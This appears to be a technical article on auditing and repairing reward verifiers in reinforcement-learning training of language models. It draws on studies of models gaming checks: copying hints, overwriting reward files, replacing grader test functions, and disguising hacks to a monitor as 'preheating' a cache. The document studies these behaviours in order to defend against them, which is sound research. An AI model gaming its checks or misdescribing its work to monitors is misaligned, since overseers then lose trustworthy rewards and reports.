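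An audit tests the verifier on the completions available at the time, but training changes what the model writes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how this might affect a verifier by having 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing a reference answer.

On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, therefore rose from 32% to 83%.

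Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger model may make one mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound. GPT-4o was a better judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage shrank as the models being judged became stronger.

In an invented example, a model improves from 40% to 80% correct on 1,000 problems, and its verifier's true-negative rate falls from 0.68 to 0.17.

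| | Wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 600 | 192 |
| After training | 200 | 166 |

The model makes a third as many mistakes, but the verifier accepts almost as many wrong answers as before. An auditor who relied on the verifier's original error rate would expect it to accept only 64 wrong answers.

However, Zhou and colleagues measured this outside reinforcement learning. They compared different models instead of following one model through training, and their judges had no reference answers. A verifier that compares answers with a reference may be more stable. Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has yet measured directly, in reinforcement learning, whether audits of fixed outputs underestimate exploitable errors.

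In one training experiment, the most common answer in each group of the model's own attempts served as the answer key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. This verifier changed along with the model, so the decline isn't surprising. Even with a fixed verifier, it makes sense to repeat the audit on recent completions and record which checkpoint produced them.

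### What the training record can't reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no analysis of the rewards can guarantee finding a verifier's mistakes without an oracle. The proof assumes that the verifier never changes, gives only accept or reject verdicts, and accepts every correct answer, so its only errors are false positives. The training record includes every prompt, completion and verdict, the model's weights, and anything calculated from these, but no other information about which answers are correct.

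Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of answer from a model, A and B. The rewards are the same whether only A is right, only B is right, or both are, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record in each case. A program that reads only this record can't tell which answer is wrong, or whether either is, even if it collects more verdicts from the same verifier.

The same argument applies to attempts to suppress hacks during training. An ideal correction would make wrong answers less likely without making correct ones less likely. If A is right, the correction must make B less likely and preserve A, and if B is right, it must do the opposite. A method that uses only the record has to make the same change in both cases, so it can't be right in both. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model restricts how far hacking can spread, but it has this limitation too, because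 it doesn't favour correct answers over wrong ones.

This result is about guarantees, and according to the paper it doesn't mean every monitor fails on every task. A reviewer who knows what a median is can see that the program doesn't sort the list. That knowledge, like extra tests and human labels, comes from outside the verifier's record.

The paper then shows how to use labels from audits that reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. From the wrong answers found in these audits, it estimates h, the change to the model's weights that would most increase hacking. It also estimates g, the change that would most increase acceptance. The correction removes from h the part that points in the same direction as g:

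$$v = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\,g$$

Each training update then subtracts a multiple of v. For a small enough step, this makes hacks less likely without changing the overall acceptance rate. Since every accepted answer is either a hack or correct, correct answers become more likely by the same amount. The guarantee requires the audits to cover every hack the model produces, although partial coverage can work if the audited hacks are similar enough to the rest. The correction must also be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's rewards for hacking.

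The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last pair but at least one mistake in the first ten digits, so copying the hint earned full reward for a wrong answer.

| Model | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
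|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The results after training are averages over five runs. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took about 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for all of them. A simpler correction that subtracted h itself did just as well by the end, reaching 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% when a quarter of the accepted answers were audited. Removing the part along g mainly helped the model improve sooner, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the labels.

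The experiment was unusually favourable to auditing. Every label was correct, and the researchers had taught the model to copy the hint before reinforcement learning began. More than half of the accepted answers were already hacks, so random audits found many. If only 1% had been hacks, 72 random audits would have found none about half the time.

It may therefore matter which answers the auditor checks. Gupta and Joshi report another experiment, in which a model learned from its own majority answers. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented its collapse when the researchers chose the problems selectively, but not when they chose them at random.

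### When imperfect checks still help

The detector whose alarms were mostly false is still useful. A person who read its 585 flagged rollouts would find 90 of the 100 hacks while reading only 6% of the total. This helps more when errors are easy to confirm, as when one input makes a program return the wrong result, than when an expert has to check a long proof for each flag.

A second detector can remove many false alarms if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose it has the same error rates and examines only the 585 flagged rollouts. It would flag 81 of the 90 hacks and about 25 of the 495 honest rollouts, so 76% of the rollouts flagged by both detectors would be hacks. If its errors were identical to the first detector's, that share would stay at 15%. A check that works differently, such as running the program on new inputs, is therefore likely to help more than having another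 language model read the same transcript.

Even a poor check can add useful information if the developer doesn't rely on it too heavily. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, models again learned from their own majority answers, but a separate verifier gave some votes more weight. Only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were correct, yet this weighting did better than ordinary majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same verifier to discard votes made the results worse.

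The most damaging faults are often common enough to find by sampling. If 5% of completions contain a trigger that the verifier always rewards, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance is about 10%. A rare hack can spread, as "Tuesday" did in Prime Intellect's forest stories, but it then becomes easier to find if the auditor keeps taking new samples.

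Recognising that a whole training run has gone wrong can also be easier than judging a single rollout. Gupta and Joshi report that an auditing agent that could not see the judge flagged all six hacked runs in an experiment with deliberately biased judges. Six runs are too few to estimate how often the agent would fail.

Sampling is least useful against hacks that are both rare and serious. If an agent overwrites its reward file once in 100,000 rollouts, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including that rollout. Preventing the agent from writing to the file is much more reliable than trying to detect the overwrite.

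## Repairing, removing or monitoring a faulty environment

After an audit confirms that a task rewards wrong answers, the developer can repair the verifier, remove the task, or keep it and check a sample of its rewarded rollouts.

| Response | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Keeps the task and stops the known hack from earning reward | A new test may reject correct answers, and other hacks may remain |
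| Remove | Quick, and can't make the verifier worse | Loses training material, often the hard tasks |
| Monitor | Possible even when nobody knows how to fix the verifier | Needs a more reliable verifier for as long as training lasts |

A developer can choose between repairing, removing and monitoring only when the fault is confined to individual tasks. If the agent can write to the file that stores its reward, the fault affects every task and the developer has to repair the environment. Removing the affected tasks would leave nothing to train on, and monitoring by sampling can miss a rare overwrite.

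### What removal costs

Discarding faulty environments tends to remove the hard tasks first. Honest attempts at these tasks rarely succeed, so training has few honest solutions to reinforce instead of a hack. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, found that hacking emerged 2.4 times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones.

In one study, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 software tasks with deliberate weaknesses, such as tests the model could edit or answers it could read. A detector checked accepted answers for suspicious code and behaviour, and the response to its alarms differed in each training run.

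| Response to an alarm | Hacks, as a share of training rollouts | Held-out tasks truly solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Remove the task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Give the answer no reward | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Leave the answer out of the update | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the task | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| Repair the task and others like it | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Removing flagged tasks was no better than doing nothing. The run removed a task after a single alarm, and by step 55 it had lost 251 of its 256 tasks. Under such a rule, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of correct answers has a 56% chance of removing a sound task with 16 correct answers (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

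Withholding the reward stopped the hacking, but it also penalised correct programs slow enough to trigger the detector's time limit, and there were more than ten times as many of these as real hacks. In another run, a language model read each answer and the reasoning behind it, then decided which to penalise. Hacking rose to 39.6% because the model in training learned to describe its hacks in innocent terms. In one rollout, it called loading the stored answers "preheating" a cache.

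The researchers were testing their own method, repair, and appear to have run each condition only once. The model had also practised on 3,000 examples of hacking before reinforcement learning began. Removal clearly failed, but it is less certain that repair works better than leaving flagged answers out of the update, because the 95% intervals overlap (37.5–55.0% and 30.8–49.2%).

### When removal works

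Removal worked much better in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of a training collection called SWE-Gym. The researchers mainly looked for tests that reject correct fixes, and found them in 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged. They attempted 588 repairs, nearly always by adding the missing requirement to the task description, but only 184 passed a second audit. They removed the tasks they couldn't repair.

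They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 audited tasks and, separately, on 512 original tasks of similar difficulty. Over three seeds, the model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had repaired descriptions, so most of the benefit came from replacing flawed tasks with sound ones. Lu and colleagues' run had no replacements, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether repair is better than removal.

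The audit also suggests that removing "hard" tasks may be less of a loss than it seems, because many of them were broken. Among the original tasks that the starting model never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

When Zhang and colleagues dropped every task the model never solved instead of auditing the tasks, the average gain over the starting model was 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the original tasks and 3.9 for the audited ones. The filter removed tasks that taught the model almost nothing, because all their rewards were zero. It kept the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved, and those supplied about a fifth of the groups from which GRPO could learn.

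### A score for keeping, fixing or dropping a task

The first version of Rajan's audit made the decision with an environment quality score:

$$Q = 0.35\,V + 0.30\,(1-H) + 0.20\,F_1 + 0.15\,D$$

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1. V measures how well the tests separate good patches from bad ones, and H is the share of the attacker's patches that pass. F₁ measures how closely a model judge's verdicts agree with the results of running the code. D estimates, from other models' pass rates, how much a model could learn from the task. The rule is to keep a task that scores above 0.70, fix one that scores from 0.40 to 0.70, and drop one that scores below 0.40.

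Of 50 tasks, 38 scored "keep", 11 "fix" and one "drop". The tests had accepted an attacker's patch on 14 tasks, so at least two of those must have scored "keep". They could have been among the three tasks whose accepted patches later proved correct, but the formula can certainly pass a hackable task. Suppose one of an attacker's three patches gets through and the other parts of the score are all 0.9:

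$$0.35(0.9) + 0.30(0.67) + 0.20(0.9) + 0.15(0.9) \approx 0.83$$

The task's score puts it in the "keep" category, although the auditor has a wrong patch that earns full reward. Rajan chose the weights by judging how directly each part measures the quality of the tests, and did not tune them on validation data. The thresholds are also a policy choice. The score seems more useful for deciding which tasks to repair first than for declaring them safe. A task should not be rated "keep" if a wrong patch is confirmed to earn full reward, whatever its average score.

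### Repairs that reject the reference solution

Rajan then tried to repair the 11 "fix" tasks automatically. One language model wrote new tests to block the attacker's patches, and another judged whether each test would block them. The judge approved repairs for 10 of the 11 tasks.

Rajan checked eight of the judge's approvals by running the new tests. Only one worked as intended, six failed on the reference solution, and one couldn't run in the existing test file. One of the bad tests expected a function that turns special characters into HTML codes to do the opposite. If such a test had gone into the environment, it would have rejected every correct patch.

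In a second run, each new test had to pass on the reference solution before it went to the judge. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 failed. Rajan estimates that discarding the failures without replacing them would have left only three of the 11 tasks repaired. With retries, the run repaired nine and cost $3.60. A plain request for additional tests worked as well as a prompt that asked for different kinds of test.

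Even the nine successes depended partly on the judge. The software ran the new tests on the reference solution but not on the wrong patch, so the judge had to predict whether they would reject it. Running the tests on that patch too would have shown whether they did.

### Every repair needs a test for new false negatives

A repaired verifier must accept the reference solution, but it can still reject correct answers. Suppose someone adds a test to the earlier median task that requires an error for an empty list, because the reference happens to raise one. The reference passes, but a correct program that returns nothing for an empty list now fails, even though the task description doesn't cover empty lists.

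A repair should therefore pass four checks before anyone trains on it:

1. The reference solution still passes.
2. The wrong answer that prompted the repair now fails.
3. Other correct answers, written differently from the reference, still pass.
4. The task description and the existing tests still ask for the same thing.

The third check is the easiest to neglect. Zhang and colleagues kept a new test only if the reference passed it, as did every previously passing sampled patch that they hadn't confirmed as wrong. The 493 tests they kept, spread across 143 tasks, caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a later sample. Training with these tests didn't detectably change held-out scores, but the held-out benchmarks also accept wrong patches, so those scores couldn't show whether the model was writing fewer wrong patches.

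Lu and colleagues automated similar checks. Their detector raised 448 false alarms about correct answers, and the checks rejected every repair that followed. This happened because a repair for a false alarm must make a correct answer fail while the reference and earlier accepted answers still pass, which is impossible if the tests give every correct answer the same result. The empty-list test shows how that assumption can fail, so the stored answers need to be varied.

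*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a study of synthetic websites for training agents, suggests tracking two numbers. The repair success rate is the share of repairs that remove the fault without creating another critical one. The false repair rate is the share of repairs made for faults that didn't exist.

Careful repair can reduce exploits without reducing task success. Gupta and Joshi describe a project that did this by hardening the graders for a set of agent tasks, which cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%.

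### Repairing early and during training

Some faults show up only when the model becomes capable enough to use them. Lu and colleagues tried to repair their environments before training but fixed only nine of the 256 tasks. Applying the same kinds of fix to similar tasks raised the total to 192. The remaining 64 had weaknesses that the starting model hadn't exposed, and repairs during training reached those too.

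*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes the same experience with a larger collection. Its developers audited their environments before training, then kept auditing them by examining rollouts, and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Public environments needed fixes too. One returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and Xiaomi's MiMo coding environment had reference solutions on a branch inside the sandbox. The MiMo finding supports the earlier claim that some of Xiaomi's environments leaked answers, but not the figure of two thirds.

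Late repairs may not undo what the model has learned. In one of Lu and colleagues' runs, the model was already hacking in 88.3% of its training rollouts when repairs began. The rate on the training tasks fell to zero within two steps, but on new tasks with unrepaired verifiers, the model still hacked 85.7% of the time after 80 more steps. A developer who finds a widespread hack should consider going back to a checkpoint from before it spread.

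### Checking a sample of rewarded answers

If the environment can't be repaired, a stronger verifier can check some of the accepted answers and correct the reward of any hack it catches. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which answers to check and how large the correction should be.

Let a be the reward for an accepted answer, c the reward that a hack should receive, and p the chance that the strong verifier checks any given accepted answer. A hack that escapes the check keeps a. For the average to equal c, a caught hack must receive a reward x such that

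$$(1-p)\,a + p\,x = c \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = a + \frac{c-a}{p}$$

With a = 1, c = 0 and p = 0.1, a caught hack receives a reward of 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9. On average, nine out of ten hacks go uncaught and receive 1, so the expected reward for a hack is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0.

The average reward is now right, but the average advantage may still be wrong. In the earlier group of eight, with one hack and seven ordinary failures, the hack gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is missed and −2.65 if it is caught. A penalty of −9 gives the same advantage as a penalty of −1 because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation. At p = 0.1, the average advantage is 0.9 × 2.65 − 0.1 × 2.65 = +2.12, so training still reinforces the hack. Without the division, the two advantages are +0.875 and −7.875, and their weighted average at the same p is zero.

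Li and colleagues prefer instead to rank the groups by how many answers the ordinary verifier accepted. They check every accepted answer, starting with the groups that have the fewest, until the budget runs out. A hack gets its largest advantage when few other answers in its group pass, so checking those groups prevents the most harm.

A caught hack receives a reward of 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b is the reward for an ordinary failure. With a = 1 and b = 0, this is −1. In a group of eight answers where the other seven fail, the penalty changes the hack's advantage from +2.65 to −2.65. If the caught hack received 0 instead, all eight rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the catch.

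The designs were tested on programming problems where a 4-billion-parameter model could replace the grader's test function with its own. At the start, about a quarter of the model's rollouts were hacks. All the designs checked about a third of the accepted answers and used the same penalty.

| Answers checked | Hacks in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Random accepted answers | 45.6–55.8% |
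| Whole groups in random order | 36.3–51.7% |
| Whole groups, fewest accepted answers first | Near zero |

The last three rows cover three runs each. The successful design needed about half as many checks as the random ones, because the number of accepted answers fell as hacking disappeared. The penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. Two settings, with one run each, checked the eight groups with the fewest accepted answers at each step. Hacking ended at 0.04% with the penalty and at 46.4% when a caught hack received only the reward for a failure.

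The correction a + (c − a)/p did suppress hacking in a second environment, an arithmetic puzzle, when Li and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation. But the resulting models scored 6.1 to 11.8 points lower on held-out problems than models trained with the preferred design. Checking every accepted answer gave held-out scores within about two points of the preferred design, which used 28% as many checks. The correction's rare, very large penalties therefore seem to have lowered scores by making the updates noisier.

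Checking can fail completely if it covers too few answers. When the preferred design checked 10% of accepted answers in the programming environment, the hacking rate ended at 40.2% in one run and 45.0% in another. When it checked 20%, hacking almost disappeared.

Lu and colleagues also tried the design on their software tasks with a 30% budget. Hacks fell to 0.17% of rollouts. The model solved 40.0% of held-out tasks, compared with 46.7% for their best repair method. The audits made 12,160 calls to a trusted verifier, which real software projects usually lack.

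All of this assumes that the strong verifier is reliable and that its errors don't depend on what the model writes. If it consistently misses a type of error, training will push the model towards that error. In Li and colleagues' environments, the strong verifier was practical to run on everything, so a developer could have used it as the reward. They haven't tested the more useful case of a verifier that is imperfect or impractical to run on everything.

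Occasionally using a perfect verifier isn't always enough to correct for a faulty one. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments that replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier every tenth step turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

### Changing the prompt

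A developer can also change the prompt's instructions about hacking. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used instructions that ranged from telling the model that hacks are undesirable to asking it to "please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity".

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a method that requests unwanted behaviour, such as reward hacking, during training so that the model is less likely to show it later, when the request is gone. The idea is that a model that cheats because it was asked to learns less about cheating unasked. The method takes little extra work and doesn't require the developer to find the fault in the verifier.

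Developers can't easily tell in advance whether a particular prompt will work. Anthropic reports that prompts which elicit the behaviour more strongly tend to inoculate better, but that the relationship is noisy and longer training sometimes weakens the effect. The LessWrong post *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* argues that the method may be no better than other changes to the training signal if the developer has only a general idea of what to prevent.

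*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation with penalties for detected hacks in a coding environment and a medical conversation environment. The best methods matched the performance of models trained without the loophole. In early coding experiments, inoculation gave only partial protection, and results varied widely between runs.

Inoculation also does not repair the verifier. Wrong answers still earn reward, so the model spends part of its training on them instead of learning the task. Inoculation makes more sense as an extra precaution against undiscovered faults than as a substitute for repairing known ones.

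### Rewarding the model for reporting a hackable task

One untested proposal is to have the model help with the audit. During training, the model could use a tool to report that a task is hackable, and an accepted report would earn a slightly higher reward than a correct answer, perhaps 1.1 instead of 1.

The model would have to support its report of a hack with two nearly identical wrong answers, only one of which uses the hack. If the verifier accepts the answer that uses the hack and rejects the other, the hack works. Model judges would confirm that both answers are wrong, and a person would check the reports the judges accept. The developer could then repair the task and look for the same fault elsewhere.

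The bonus has to allow for mistakes by the judges. If they accept only 80% of valid reports, a reward of 1.1 for each accepted report averages 0.88 per valid report, which is still less than the reward of 1 for the hack. The reward for an accepted report would have to exceed 1.25.

A larger bonus for reporting faults gives the model more reason to make false reports. Developers could include some tasks they believe to be secure, to see whether the model reports those too, and some with known faults, to see whether it hacks them without reporting them. The reporting system would be another verifier the model could exploit, so it would need its own audit. The training would also make the model better at finding hacks, which could be harmful if it later has a reason to use them. Unlike with inoculation, though, developers would learn which tasks to repair.

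### What the audit report should contain

An audit report should let someone else repeat the tests and see what the tests left out. Here is an invented example for an environment with 1,000 tasks in which a model repairs invoice programs.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions | Environment 1.4, test software 2.0, starting checkpoint of the model, attacker model and its settings |
| Intended result | Correct totals for every valid invoice; no changes to the tests; full reward only if all hidden tests pass |
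| Probes | An empty patch on all 1,000 tasks: none accepted. One wrong program on each of 600 tasks and one correct program on each of the other 400 |
| False-positive rate | 9 of 600 wrong programs accepted: 1.5% (95% interval 0.8–2.8%) |
| False-negative rate | 24 of 400 correct programs rejected: 6.0% (95% interval 4.1–8.8%) |
| No verdict | 11 further runs timed out; not included in either rate |
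| Confirmed example | Task 212: the program ignores a second discount, and returns 90 instead of 81 for the attached invoice |
| Action taken | Six tasks repaired and retested, three removed; tests relaxed on 20 of the 24 tasks that rejected a correct program, four still under review |
| Not tested | Network access, attacks with more than one attempt, programs written late in training |
| Next audit | After 500 training steps or on 1 March 2027, whichever comes first |

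The intervals use Wilson's method and treat the tasks as a random sample. They describe the environment before the repairs, so the auditor would have to measure both rates again afterwards. Using one program per task avoids correlated errors on the same task.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own completions at the start and end of training. They also recommend reporting an oracle's score alongside the training reward, as well as the settings for extracting answers.

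Auditors should publish the evidence with each confirmed example of a fault. Zhang and colleagues released their audit verdicts with the patches and scripts they had run, so anyone who disagrees with a verdict can check it. If an example would show readers how to hack a widely used environment, the auditor can give the details to the environment's maintainers and publish only the type of fault.

The environment should be audited again by the scheduled date at the latest, and immediately if the verifier, the agent's tools or the starting model changes.
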